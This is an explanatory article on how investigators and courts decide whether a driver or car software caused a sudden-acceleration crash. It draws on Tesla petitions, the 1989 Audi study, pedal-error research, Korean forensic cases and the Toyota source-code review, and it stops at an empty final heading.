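# Attributing fault between human operators and software when the manufacturer holds the evidence

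## What has to be decided when an operator blames the machine?

Many cars and aircraft have software between the operator's controls and the engine, motor or control surfaces. After a crash, the operator (the driver or pilot in charge at the time) may say the machine acted on its own, while the manufacturer says the operator made a mistake. Choosing between the two accounts is hard because the manufacturer usually holds the source code, the stored data and the expertise to interpret both. US juries have heard such disputes over Toyota's electronic throttles and Tesla's driver-assistance software. Air accident investigators face a similar problem when crew and automation work against each other.

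A crash on the evening of 6 May 2019 has most of the usual elements of such a dispute. A woman was turning her 2018 Tesla Model 3 into her driveway when, according to a complaint to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, "the car accelerated suddenly and violently" into the stone front wall of the house. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) sets out the complaint and the driver's statement that she had stopped and was waiting for the garage door to open. Two months after the crash, Tesla (2019) sent her a letter with a different account, based on the vehicle log, the detailed record that its software keeps. Tesla said the car was moving at about 5 miles per hour when she "manually pressed" the accelerator, which went from roughly 0% to as much as 88% in about a second. It concluded that the car had "operated without fault".

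NHTSA sided with Tesla, which had supplied both the log and the front-camera video. The video shows that the car never stopped and that the garage doors stayed shut. By NHTSA's reading of the log, the accelerator returned to zero about 0.9 seconds before impact and the driver braked half a second later, too late to avoid hitting the wall. But the event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of speed, pedal and brake data around a crash, did not record that braking. Tesla said it could not look into the discrepancy without an original copy of the EDR report, and NHTSA had only an incomplete copy from Brian Sparks, who was petitioning for a recall.

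### The possible findings

Sudden unintended acceleration is strong acceleration that the driver says he or she did not command. The term describes the driver's report, whatever the cause.

One possible cause is operator error, typically pedal misapplication, in which a driver presses the accelerator while meaning to brake. A driver who does this may honestly report braking, because the mistake is believing that their foot is on the brake. In CBS News' *San Jose Woman Claims New Tesla Auto-Accelerated Into Garage*, a driver named Gupta said that her foot was on the brake when her car shot forward, but she could have sincerely believed this and been wrong.

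Drivers who blame the machine usually mean a hardware or software fault, in which a sensor, circuit or program makes the car apply power that nobody requested. A broken part supports this finding only if it failed before the crash and in a way that explains it. NHTSA found one Tesla with a fault in its accelerator pedal assembly, but concluded that the force of the driver's foot during the crash had probably caused the damage.

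Design-induced error lies between these two. The operator makes the mistake, but the machine's layout or behaviour made it more likely. Costas Lakafossis made this argument to NHTSA in *Motor Vehicle Defect Petition to recall all Tesla cars* (2023). Teslas slow down when the driver lifts off the accelerator, so a driver can drive for long stretches without touching the brake. Lakafossis wanted an interlock that would make drivers take their foot off the pedals now and then and press the brake before stopping completely.

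NHTSA refused the request in March 2026. Its *Defect Petition Interlock Request* (2026) gives several reasons, some stronger than others. One is that vehicle data showed the cars responding properly to their drivers' inputs. That answers an allegation of faulty electronics, but Lakafossis's theory also predicts that the car will respond properly when a driver presses the wrong pedal. Another weak reason is that other electric cars also offer one-pedal driving, since a common design can still lead to errors. The better reasons are that NHTSA found only a handful of collisions that might fit the theory, and no evidence that the interlock would have prevented them. The agency's 2021 review had found that about 51% of the crashes happened in the driver's first six months with the car. Unfamiliar controls could explain that figure, but it is hard to interpret without a comparison with other makes.

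A crash can also have both human and software causes, since a driver's mistake can start an event that a better safeguard would have stopped. Tesla's cars carry software that is meant to detect a pedal error and cut the power. NHTSA found that it had activated in about 13% of the sudden-acceleration crashes with log data, but Tesla had designed the original version for cars travelling straight at an obstacle, and in most of the crashes the driver was steering.

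Occasionally none of these explanations is right. Sparks cited a parked, empty Model S that moved down a driveway, because nobody could accuse the driver of pressing anything. The log showed that the motors had received no power, and NHTSA concluded that the car had most likely slid on fresh snow.

### Why "no fault found" is a limited finding

NHTSA reviewed crash data for 118 of the 217 crashes in its 2021 analysis. The data were not available for 80 others, and the agency did not obtain them for the remaining 19. In its published denial, NHTSA nevertheless attributes the sudden-acceleration crashes in the complaints to pedal misapplication without repeating that limit. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion in the agency's shorter closing summary, which covers "every instance in which event data was available".

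The same caution applies to the agency's latest decision, on 4 December 2026, to deny a petition that alleged an electronics fault in an estimated 2.2 million Teslas. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that NHTSA found "no basis to correlate" the petitioner's hypothesis with the reports of sudden acceleration, and that the finding applies only to the incidents reviewed.

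A search that finds nothing is still evidence. How much it is worth depends on how likely the search was to catch a fault if there was one. Call the probability of a fault before the search *p*, and the chance that the search would detect a real fault *d*. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of a fault after an empty search is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a machine fault is 10% before a search that finds nothing. If the search would catch nine faults in ten, the probability falls to about 1%, but if it would catch only one in ten, the probability is still about 9%. Much of the argument over manufacturers' records is about *d*, the chance that a search would catch a fault that exists. A common-cause fault is difficult to catch because it corrupts both the machine's behaviour and its record of that behaviour, so that the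 record appears to confirm a command from the operator. Reading more logs of the same kind barely raises *d* for such a fault.

### From pedal to command to record

In older cars, a cable ran from the accelerator to the engine's throttle, the valve that controls how much air enters the engine. Electronic throttle control removes the cable. When the driver presses the pedal, sensors (usually two, so that the system can compare them) turn its position into voltages. A converter turns these into numbers, which a processor uses to calculate how much power to supply. In a petrol car, the processor then opens the throttle with a small motor; in an electric car, it sets the torque, or turning force, of the drive motor. Safety checks run at the same time and should cut the power if the readings don't match.

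Partway along this path, the pedal reading also travels over the car's internal network, where the recorders copy it. The EDR holds recent values in temporary memory and saves them permanently when a crash triggers it, while the vehicle log stores values at set intervals as the car runs. In the Model 3, according to NHTSA, the EDR recorded speed five times a second to the nearest mile per hour, and the log recorded it once a second but to a twentieth of a mile per hour.

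A log entry of "accelerator 88%" is a processed sensor reading rather than a direct measurement of what the driver's foot did. If a fault arose after the reading, between the processor and the motor, the log would show power without a matching pedal movement. NHTSA looked for that pattern in the Tesla data and did not find it, which is good evidence against faults of that type. But if a fault corrupted the reading itself, the motor and the recorders would all receive the same false number, and the log would look just like a driver's mistake. Whether Tesla's paired sensors and monitoring processor rule this out depends on its particular circuits.

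Agreement between an EDR and a vehicle log is weaker evidence than it seems, because both depend on the same pedal sensors. NHTSA observed that the accelerator data has no other source. The brake record is a better cross-check because, as Tesla told the Model 3 driver, brake readings come from separate sensors.

### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | Who holds it | Who can read it | What it can prove |
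|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Operator, passengers, bystanders | Anyone | What people perceived and did before and after; weak on which pedal a foot was on |
| Physical traces | Whoever has the wreck or the scene: owner, insurer, police | Crash reconstruction and electronics experts | Speed, direction, hard braking, broken parts; a momentary software error may leave no trace |
| Outside video | Householders, businesses, other drivers | Anyone | An independent check on movement, timing and sometimes brake lights; rarely shows the foot |
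| EDR | Usually the owner, since the unit is in the car | People with the right retrieval tool and reporting software | A few seconds of speed, pedal and brake data; repeats any sensor error |
| Vehicle log | Manufacturer, on the car or on company servers | Manufacturer; outsiders only in part | A longer sequence of events, with fault codes; repeats any sensor error |
| Source code | Manufacturer | Software experts with the company's consent or a court order | Whether a given fault could happen; seldom that it did happen in this crash |
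| Complaint histories | Regulator and manufacturer | Anyone, where the regulator publishes them | A pattern worth investigating; not the cause of any one crash |
| Repair histories | Manufacturer, repair shops, sometimes the owner | Mechanics and engineers | Earlier or later faults in the same parts; not a fault that nobody diagnosed |

Someone can hold a record without being able to read it. Gupta had video from her own home camera, but told CBS News that she had repeatedly asked Tesla for the log. In another case, Electrek reported that an outside analyst named Hughes worked out parts of Tesla's proprietary log format without the full plain-text data. He could see an almost complete press of the accelerator and no press of the brake, which agreed with the company's account. His analysis is a partial check on whether Tesla reported its log honestly, but it cannot test whether the sensors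 sent the log accurate readings.

Outsiders with partial data can also reach badly wrong conclusions. Ronald Belt, who wrote two papers on sudden acceleration in Teslas, analysed the EDR report from the May 2019 crash and proposed that a faulty brake light switch had made the brake pedal act like an accelerator. Tesla's reporting software had printed the acceleration figures with the sign reversed, so that speeding up looked like slowing down. NHTSA rejected the theory partly for that reason, and faulted Belt for not noticing that the acceleration figures conflicted with the speed data in the same report. But the original error was in Tesla's software, and the company corrected it only in a later version.

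### The legal terms

The party who bears the burden of proof has to prove a fact, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced or absent. In a US civil suit the burden normally falls on the person who sues, though some rules shift it. The usual civil standard is that the claim is more likely true than not, often expressed as a probability over 50%. A criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard that courts have not agreed on a number for. If nobody can tell whether a driver or a car commanded the power, one jury may properly acquit the driver of a crime and another may properly reject a claim against the manufacturer. These verdicts are consistent because in each case the party with the burden of proof failed to meet it.

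Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. It is the main way an injured person can get source code and internal engineering documents, generally under a court order that keeps trade secrets confidential. A driver who never sues cannot use it. If a party has lost or withheld evidence, a court may allow an adverse inference, which is an assumption that the evidence would have hurt that party.

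A claim against a manufacturer typically rests on a product defect. US law commonly recognises three kinds: a manufacturing flaw in one unit, an unsafe design shared by every unit, and a failure to give adequate warnings or instructions. A cracked sensor would be a manufacturing flaw. Faulty software that the maker installs in every car is usually a design defect, as is a control layout that makes mistakes likely. The claimant must also show that the defect caused the harm.

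Comparative fault lets a jury divide responsibility by percentage. If an injured driver's losses are $1 million and the jury puts 70% of the fault on the driver and 30% on the manufacturer, the simplest version of the rule gives the driver $300,000. Many states would give that driver nothing, because they bar claimants whose share of the fault passes about half.

### Regulator, investigator and court

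On 19 June 2026 a 2025 Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on. In July the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US accident investigator, published preliminary facts in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). It reported that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's system that steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to keep watch. Data from the car indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 miles per hour when it crashed.

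The NTSB's job is to find causes and recommend improvements, and it cannot order a recall or punish anyone. After finding that a pedal was at 100%, its investigators still have to ask why the driver pressed it and whether the car or its software contributed. Notebookcheck reported that the preliminary findings confirmed the driver's responsibility, but it undercut that claim by noting that investigators were still examining the cause. When the NTSB (2021) released early facts about another fatal Tesla crash in Texas, it warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause from them.

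NHTSA decides a different question, which is whether a type of vehicle has a defect that presents an unreasonable risk to safety. If it does, the agency can order a recall. NHTSA can also ask a manufacturer for evidence directly, as it did when it wrote to Tesla about Lakafossis's petition (NHTSA, 2023). In deciding whether to grant a petition, the agency may weigh its resources, its priorities and its chance of winning in court. A denial can therefore mean that the agency considered an investigation a poor use of effort, and it is not a ruling on any individual driver. The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that NHTSA was also examining the Katy crash. Separately, the agency was investigating how the self-driving feature performs in fog and other poor visibility, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles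 regardless of what the Katy driver did.

Courts decide whether particular parties are guilty or liable. KOGO's *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the Katy driver faced a manslaughter charge and the victim's family was suing both him and Tesla. The prosecution has to prove the driver's guilt, so a reasonable possibility that the car malfunctioned could be enough to acquit him. That possibility alone would not be enough for the family to win its civil case against Tesla, because the family has to prove its claim.

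## How do investigators know that a driver pressed the wrong pedal?

Few cars have a camera pointed at the pedals, so investigators nearly always have to infer where the driver's foot was. They rule out faults in the car, read whatever data it saved and look for physical traces of the foot. They also rely on research into how often drivers hit the wrong pedal and why they fail to notice. Much of that research goes back to a dispute in the 1980s over the Audi 5000.

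### The Audi 5000 and the argument by elimination

By early 1982, 107 owners had complained to Audi about sudden-acceleration accidents, according to Multinational Monitor (1987). Audi said it could find nothing wrong with the cars, suggested that a floor mat might be trapping the accelerator, and began the first of five recalls. The complaints continued, and in October 1987 NHTSA ordered an independent review that also covered other makes.

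For *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (1989), Pollard and Sussman, who worked at a federal transport research centre, studied ten vehicle models, including two versions of the Audi 5000, with a panel of eight outside specialists. The manufacturers gave them circuit diagrams and the source code of the control programs. They set out to explain surges that began at a standstill or very low speed, typically as the driver shifted out of Park, and during which the brakes seemed to fail.

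The investigators inferred pedal error by ruling out other causes. An engine needs an open throttle to produce high power, and in these cars only the driver's foot or the cruise control could open it fully. A worn cable or a floor mat could hold it open, but a mechanic would normally find that afterwards. The investigators ran cruise-control units for several months at temperatures from 0 to 150°F, with unsteady voltage and radio interference. NHTSA's test centre also fired several hundred sparks of up to 25,000 volts at each car. Neither test produced a significant throttle opening.

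The brakes also worked in testing. After a simulated cruise-control surge lasting two seconds, a 60-pound push on the brake pedal stopped both Audis within 19 feet of their starting points. Only a handful of the thousands of cars in the complaints showed the physical damage that brake failure leaves. Pollard and Sussman called driver error the "inescapable conclusion" in cases with no sign of a stuck throttle or a cruise-control fault.

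Some of Pollard and Sussman's supporting evidence is less decisive. Almost none of the incidents involved manual cars, which they attributed to the careful footwork that a manual gearbox demands. But a clutch also lets a driver disconnect a racing engine, so a real surge in a manual car would less often end in a crash. In their brake tests with the throttle held wide open, some cars needed 175 pounds or more of pedal force to brake as hard as possible, and about half of women cannot keep that up for a few seconds. A driver could therefore press the correct pedal and honestly report that the brakes had failed. *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause* (Belt, 2025) also starts from drivers' reports of weak brakes, and it rejects the study's conclusion. However, this kind of weak braking occurs only when the throttle is already open, so it cannot explain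 what opened the throttle.

A more serious limit is that Pollard and Sussman studied older technology. They could dismiss the engine computers because none of them could move the throttle. In a car with electronic throttle control, a computer does move the throttle, so that step of their argument no longer works.

The study nevertheless influenced how NHTSA treated complaints for decades. Joan Claybrook, a former head of the advocacy group Public Citizen, argued in KPBS's *Runaway Cars* (2010) that officials had mostly dismissed later cases because they assumed the driver had panicked. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described how NHTSA sorted complaints using signs of pedal error from the 1989 study, so that investigators could spend their time on cases where pedal error was unlikely. That aim is sensible, but a software fault that looked like pedal error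 would be among the cases that got the least attention.

### Why a sincere driver can be wrong

The best-known explanation comes from the psychologist Richard Schmidt. In *Unintended acceleration*, Schmidt (1989) argued that drivers who surge forward at start-up choose the right action but carry it out inaccurately. The driver decides to brake, but small variations in muscle force and timing carry the foot to the accelerator. Because the decision was correct, the driver has little reason to suspect an error. When the car moves, the driver naturally presses the same pedal harder, which makes the car go faster. Schmidt's review covers episodes lasting as long as 12 seconds.

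Pollard and Sussman offered further reasons why a driver might wrongly believe they had pressed only the brake. In every high-complaint car they tested, a driver could press both pedals with one foot, and the car would move even though it felt much like pressing the brake alone. An overloaded driver may also remember the movement they intended instead of the one they made. After a blow to the head, some people lose their memory of the crash and assume they did what they normally do.

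In three experiments, a few drivers pressed the accelerator instead of the brake after the experimenter made the car surge. NHTSA's test centre put 32 ordinary drivers in an Audi 5000 whose idle speed the experimenter could suddenly raise. One of them pressed the wrong pedal, and the experimenter had to cut the engine. John Tomerlin ran a similar test with 130 drivers for the magazine *Road & Track* and saw two such errors. He saw one more among 169 drivers in a car whose throttle he could open fully. In total, four of the 331 drivers made the error, or roughly 1%.

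In each case the car surged first and the human mistake followed. Pollard and Sussman had found that the idle-speed controller in some Audi 5000s could fail and accelerate the car at less than 0.3 g (three-tenths of the acceleration of gravity) for under two seconds. An Audi driver who said that the car had jumped forward by itself could have been right about the initial surge but mistaken about what kept the car accelerating.

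### How common is the mistake?

In *Cars gone wild*, Schmidt and Young (2010) searched more than a million North Carolina police reports from 1979 to 1995. They used keywords to narrow these to about 20,000 suspicious cases, then read the officers' narratives and identified 3,740 crashes caused by pedal errors, under 0.4% of the total. About 92% of these crashes happened during driving and the rest during parking, and most of the drivers were not in a hurry. A separate search found only 39 start-up surges of the kind described in the 1989 study, and none of those drivers blamed themselves.

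Schmidt and Young then suggested that pedal errors might explain all of the surge reports of 2009 and 2010, but their data cannot support that. The search picked out errors that drivers had recognised or admitted, so it shows that people often hit the wrong pedal, but not that the drivers who deny it are mistaken. *Variability in Circumstances Underlying Pedal Errors* (2018) raises the further objection that nobody had investigated the causes of the North Carolina crashes in depth. The 2010 paper lists Exponent, a consultancy that carmakers hire for such disputes, among its affiliations, but declares no conflict of interest.

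NHTSA studied the subject again in *Pedal Application Errors* (2012). Safety Research & Strategies (2012), a consultancy that campaigns on vehicle defects, objected that the agency had used raw counts where it needed rates. The objection matters for any claim about which drivers or cars are most at risk, because a group that drives more will make more errors even if it is no more error-prone.

A later NHTSA estimate is that about 16,000 pedal-error crashes happen in the US each year. *Pedal Misapplication Study* (Ekambaram, Frox and colleagues, 2023) cites that figure and notes that the true number may be higher, since drivers often insist that they pressed the correct pedal. The study found 43 UK cases in a database of crashes that specialists had examined in detail between 2012 and 2023. At around 200 investigations a year, that is roughly 2%, though the database is not a random sample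 of crashes. About 49% of the UK errors happened at start-up, compared with about 1% in North Carolina. Much of the gap is probably due to method, because the North Carolina search relied heavily on what drivers told the police.

The largest recent set of disputed cases comes from South Korea. *No evidence of 'unintended acceleration' in cars* (Moon, 2024) reports that the National Forensic Service, the government's forensic laboratory, reviewed 364 claims of sudden acceleration since 2020. The laboratory concluded that the driver had pressed the accelerator in all 321 cases it could analyse; the cars in the other 43 were too badly damaged.

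These results rest mainly on EDR data. Moon calls the recorders tamper-proof, but they can still record a false reading from the pedal sensor. Critics cited a similar record against the laboratory. Asia Business Daily's *At Sicheong Station, "Driver Fault" Likelihood Increases but "Cannot Be Trusted"* points out that EDR analysis had never confirmed a surge. That could mean that such surges do not happen, or that an EDR cannot reveal them.

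### From drivers in general to one driver

Suppose that 19 out of 20 drivers who report a surge pressed the wrong pedal. A court that always blamed the driver would be wrong in one case out of 20, and it couldn't use the statistic to identify that case. The driver's own account helps little, because sincere drivers in both groups say they were braking.

Evidence is useful when it is much more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose video would show steady brake lights in 80% of real faults but only 2% of pedal errors. If the probability of a fault was 5% before anyone saw the video, footage of steady brake lights would raise it to about 68%, and footage without them would lower it to about 1%.

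Investigators combined such evidence after a crash in Seoul on the evening of 1 July 2024. A 68-year-old professional bus driver, surnamed Cha, drove his car the wrong way near City Hall and onto a pavement, killing nine people. He said that the car had accelerated by itself and that the brakes were stiff and did not work. According to police findings reported in Daum News' *'Poor driving' caused car crash near Seoul City Hall that killed 9* (2024), the forensic service found no mechanical defect in the acceleration or braking systems and judged that the EDR was working normally. The EDR showed repeated presses of the accelerator and no braking in the five seconds before the crash.

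The police also had evidence that did not depend on the car's accelerator sensors. A pattern on the sole of Cha's shoe matched the accelerator pedal. Asia Business Daily's *Vertical 'Accelerator Pedal' Mark on Shoe Sole* adds that a strong impact can leave such marks. A collision drives the foot into whatever pedal it is on, so the mark is stronger evidence of where the foot was at impact than of where it was several seconds earlier. The lack of a brake mark proves less than the accelerator mark does, because the examiners reported no trace of the brake pedal on Cha's shoe even though, according to the EDR, he braked after hitting another vehicle.

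In mid-July, The Korea Times (2024) reported that the brake lights had appeared to be on in video, and that the forensic service attributed this to reflections from buildings or flickering. Two weeks later, the police said that footage from security cameras and nearby cars showed the lights off. If they were off, that is strong evidence that the driver was not pressing the brake, because brake lights normally have their own switch at the brake pedal and a false accelerator reading would not turn them off. On many electric cars, lit brake lights are weaker evidence that the driver was braking, because the lights can also come on when the car slows by itself.

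The case against Cha is strong because the shoe, the video, the condition of the brakes and the EDR agree, and a single fault could hardly have falsified all four. The EDR alone would have made a much weaker case. The courts rejected his claim. The Star's *South Korean Supreme Court confirms five-year sentence for driver* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court upheld a five-year prison term, which an appeal court had reduced from seven and a half years.

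Damage to the pedal itself, as in the Tesla with the broken pedal assembly, can help in the same way as a shoe mark.

### Can the design share the blame?

Even when the evidence shows that the driver pressed the wrong pedal, the car may have made the mistake more likely. Pollard and Sussman measured the pedals of 17 cars. The models with high complaint rates had pedals that were about two and a half inches or less apart sideways and close in height. The pattern had exceptions, such as the Honda Civic, which had a similar layout but few complaints, perhaps because it was less powerful. Complaints also fell steeply as owners drove more miles, as one would expect if unfamiliar controls were part of the problem.

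Pollard and Sussman considered moving the pedals apart and raising the brake, but warned that this might slightly delay braking. They found no safety drawback in a shift lock, which keeps the gear lever in Park until the driver presses the brake. Between September 1986 and November 1988, Audi 5000s with the lock had a complaint rate about 60% lower than those without it. The United States later required the lock on new automatic cars.

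This decline supports pedal error, but it is less conclusive than Schmidt and Young suggest. They treat it as a crucial test that confirms pedal error and rules out a defect in the car. However, a shift lock ensures that the driver's foot is on the brake when the car goes into gear, so it would also prevent many crashes from a real surge, as well as the mixed cases in which a small jolt from the engine startles the driver into pressing the accelerator.

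Costas Lakafossis wanted a similar remedy for Teslas, requiring drivers to press the brake before the car could stop fully and engage reverse. His *Motor Vehicle Defect Petition to recall all Tesla cars* describes the suspected error step by step. The driver gets used to the car slowing and stopping without the brake pedal. While preparing to park, the driver lifts off the accelerator and lets the foot hover over it. The car then brakes by itself. Feeling the car slow and a pedal underfoot, the driver mistakes the accelerator for the brake and pushes harder.

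NHTSA denied the petition on 18 March 2026, in a decision covering 2,259,157 cars from model years 2013 to 2023. Lakafossis mainly blamed automatic braking, in which software controls when the car slows. NHTSA noted that other electric cars also offer one-pedal driving, but this doesn't address that part of the argument, because in ordinary one-pedal driving the car slows predictably as the driver eases off the accelerator.

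The agency also misdescribed the remedy. It wrote in its summary that Lakafossis wanted measures to make drivers occasionally take their foot off the pedals, but he regarded that habit as the danger. The agency may have found few collisions partly because it read the petition narrowly. In a 2023 letter to Tesla, NHTSA described the proposal as an interlock for shifts between drive and reverse, although Lakafossis's theory also covers a driver simply pulling forward into a garage.

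Even so, NHTSA was right that the case for this interlock was weak. The 1980s lock kept the car in Park if the driver pressed the wrong pedal. The one Lakafossis proposed would not cut the power if a driver who was already moving hit the accelerator, so it could help only by building a habit of braking, and nobody had shown that it would. His account of the error is plausible, but most of his evidence is that these crashes tend to happen during parking, which is also when drivers of other cars need to switch pedals. A better test would compare crash rates between similar cars with and without automatic braking, much as the 1989 study compared Audis with and without the lock.

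Other remedies are designed on the assumption that drivers will sometimes press the wrong pedal. Ekambaram and colleagues report that since 2019 new London buses have had to carry a light that shows which pedal the driver is pressing. They also want safety ratings or regulations to encourage software that detects pedal errors. United Nations Regulation No. 175, in force since 2025, now sets a standard for software that limits acceleration when a driver in a stationary car floors the accelerator with an obstacle close ahead. Japan plans to require such systems on new models of automatic car from September 2028.

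This approach can prevent a crash even if no one has established why the accelerator reading was high, as long as the software and the motor still work. But a standard based on a stationary car with an obstacle ahead covers only some of these errors. Most of the North Carolina crashes happened while driving, and Tesla's original software was not designed for drivers who were turning.

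## What did the Toyota throttle cases establish?

Toyota gave the Camry electronic throttle control for the 2002 model year, so when Camry drivers reported surges, investigators could not rule out the engine computer the way Pollard and Sussman had for older cars. NASA engineers examined the software for the US government, and experts working for injured drivers later examined it under confidentiality rules. Both groups read much of the same code, but they disagreed about what it could do.

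### Floor mats, sticky pedals and the remaining complaints

NHTSA received 426,911 complaints of all kinds from 2000 to 2010. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) counted 9,698 reports of unintended acceleration among them, including 3,054 about Toyotas. NASA found that reports did not consistently rise when Toyota switched its models to electronic throttles, but clearly rose after publicity. This pattern is hard to interpret because news coverage can prompt people to report real faults as well as imagined ones.

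The first confirmed causes were mechanical. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) describes a fatal crash near San Diego on 28 August 2009, in a Lexus that a dealer had lent to a customer. The car had a floor mat made for a different model, and investigators found the accelerator pedal melted onto it. Three days before the crash, another customer who drove the same car had complained that the mat trapped the pedal. Toyota had already recalled some mats in 2007. After the crash, it recalled 3.8 million vehicles to reshape or replace the pedals, and added 1.1 million more in January 2010. That same month, it recalled about 2.3 million vehicles, many of them already covered by the floor mat recalls, because friction inside the pedal assembly could keep the accelerator from returning.

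A trapped pedal typically causes a long, high-speed surge after the driver has deliberately pressed the accelerator hard. Most complaints instead described a car that surged from a standstill or a very low speed, and drivers often said they had been braking. NHTSA attributed these surges mainly to drivers pressing the accelerator by mistake, while many drivers and their lawyers suspected the electronics. Neither recall covered the 2005 Camry, the model at the centre of the later trials.

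### What NASA tested and what it could not rule out

NHTSA enlisted NASA in March 2010. Toyota gave the NASA team its circuit drawings, meetings with its engineers and more than 280,000 lines of source code. The team focused on the 2005 Camry and also examined six Toyotas that NHTSA had obtained from people who had complained. It searched the code with automated tools, built models of the throttle functions and introduced electrical faults into test rigs and cars. It also exposed the six cars to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels. The interference slowed or stalled some engines but never made a car surge.

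NASA identified two ways in which the system could, in theory, open the throttle wide without leaving a fault code. One required two electrical faults in the pedal sensors, each within a narrow range of resistance and in the right order, so that the false voltages looked like a valid command from the driver. One complainant's pedal had one of these two faults. A tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that can grow from tin plating, had partly connected the two sensor signals. However, such shorts would normally set fault codes, and Toyota's warranty records did not show the expected pattern of codes.

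The other possibility was a software malfunction that opened the throttle while the main processor otherwise ran the engine normally. The team searched the code for a way this could happen and found none.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had reported. It added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur", and that no reasonable amount of testing could show that software this complex was free of errors. NASA's engineers could not see inside the engine computer as it ran, left timing faults out of the study, and did not assess how Toyota had managed safety while developing the system. In public, Ray LaHood, then Secretary of Transportation, was less cautious and announced that electronics had not caused high-speed surges in Toyotas.

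The study also explained how a driver could brake hard and still fail to stop. Suction from the engine helps the driver press the brakes, but an engine produces little of it when the throttle is wide open, so a driver who pumps the pedal can use up the stored suction. NHTSA tested a six-cylinder 2005 Camry at speeds up to 30 mph with its throttle partly open and no stored suction left. Slowing the car at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity took 112 pounds of force on the brake pedal.

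### The source code review

In 2011, Toyota agreed to let the plaintiffs' experts read its source code, which it had called its "crown jewels". The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases* reports that a lawyer for the plaintiffs expected to hire up to 12 experts for as long as a year, at a cost of up to $1.5 million. Plaintiffs in hundreds of consolidated claims could share that cost, but a driver suing alone could rarely afford it.

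Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software (the programs built into machines), led seven engineers in the review from January 2012. They worked in a secure room in Maryland. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), guards stopped anyone from carrying paper in or out, and visitors could not wear belts or watches. Barr's report, which ran to more than 800 pages, remained confidential. The public can read redacted versions of his slides and testimony, so outsiders can check his reasoning but not the code behind it.

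Barr (2013) writes in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* that his team had more time than NASA's and read more of the code, including the program on a second chip that monitored the main processor. NASA had not received that program, and a Toyota witness testified that the company had not received it from its supplier either.

Barr also testified that Toyota had given NASA wrong information. By his account, NASA believed that the main processor's memory had hardware to detect and correct errors, which the 2005 Camry lacked. Toyota had also told NASA that the software used at most 41% of a critical area of memory, but Barr calculated 94%. If he was right on both points, NASA's search was less likely to catch a fault than NASA had thought.

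### Barr's explanation of the Bookout crash

Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in September 2007 when, by her account, her 2005 Camry would not stop. The car ran down the exit ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died, and Bookout spent five months recovering. Toyota's lawyer argued that Bookout had pumped the accelerator by mistake and braked too late, according to slides by Koopman (2014), the other software expert who testified for the plaintiffs.

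The 2005 Camry's recorder did not save data from before a crash, so no recording could show which pedal the driver had pressed. Nobody recovered a trace of the alleged software fault either. The plaintiffs therefore had to show what the software could do and then argue that it had probably done so in this crash.

According to Barr's trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the Camry's main processor ran 24 small programs, called tasks, and an operating system switched rapidly between them. The operating system kept one bit in memory for each task, a 1 or a 0, to show whether that task should run. If something changed a task's bit, the operating system would stop running that task while the others continued, a failure Barr called "task death".

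Memory can change by accident when a hardware fault flips a bit or when a programming error makes one part of the software write over memory that belongs to another. Barr found several such programming errors. One involved the stack, a 4,096-byte block where the software keeps temporary data. The software could fill 94% of the stack, and some functions could call themselves repeatedly and use still more. If the stack overflowed, the excess could overwrite the operating system's data.

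The parties called the most important task "Task X" to keep its real name confidential. It read the accelerator pedal, calculated how far to open the throttle and stored the result as a number, updated every eight milliseconds. A separate task read the number and drove the throttle motor. If Task X stopped running, the motor task would keep using the last stored number, so the throttle would stay where it was and the accelerator pedal would have no effect. Further memory corruption could change the stored number and open the throttle wider. Barr argued that a single event could both stop Task X and change the number, because corruption can spread through memory.

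Toyota had several layers of protection, and Barr described a gap in each:

- The software kept second copies of many important values so that it could detect unwanted changes. It kept no second copy of the operating system's task list or of the throttle number.
- Five failsafe modes could limit the engine's power or stop it, but they all ran inside Task X and would stop when it did. Most fault codes also depended on Task X.
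- A watchdog timer, which restarts the processor if the software stops checking in, could not detect the death of most tasks.
- The monitor chip compared the actual brake signal with the main processor's version of it. Task death would freeze the main processor's version, so the chip would notice a difference only when the driver next pressed or released the brake.

The last gap matters most for a driver who is already braking when Task X stops running. The monitor chip would not act until the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which few people would think to do in a car that will not stop. Barr said Toyota could have programmed the chip, at no extra cost per car, to restart the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing.

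Engineers tested the theory by deliberately stopping tasks in real Camrys. In one test, with the cruise control set to 68 mph, the car passed 90 mph and no failsafe acted for 30 seconds. In another, at about 45 mph, the driver was pressing the brake lightly when the task stopped, and the failsafe acted only after the driver released the pedal. Of the 24 tasks, 15 stopped without being detected in at least one test. These results are good evidence of what a Camry would do after a task stopped, but not that tasks stop on the road, because the engineers induced every failure.

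Testing every possibility was infeasible because each of the 24 tasks can be either running or dead, which gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations, not counting variations in speed, pedal use or timing.

### Koopman's evidence and the verdict

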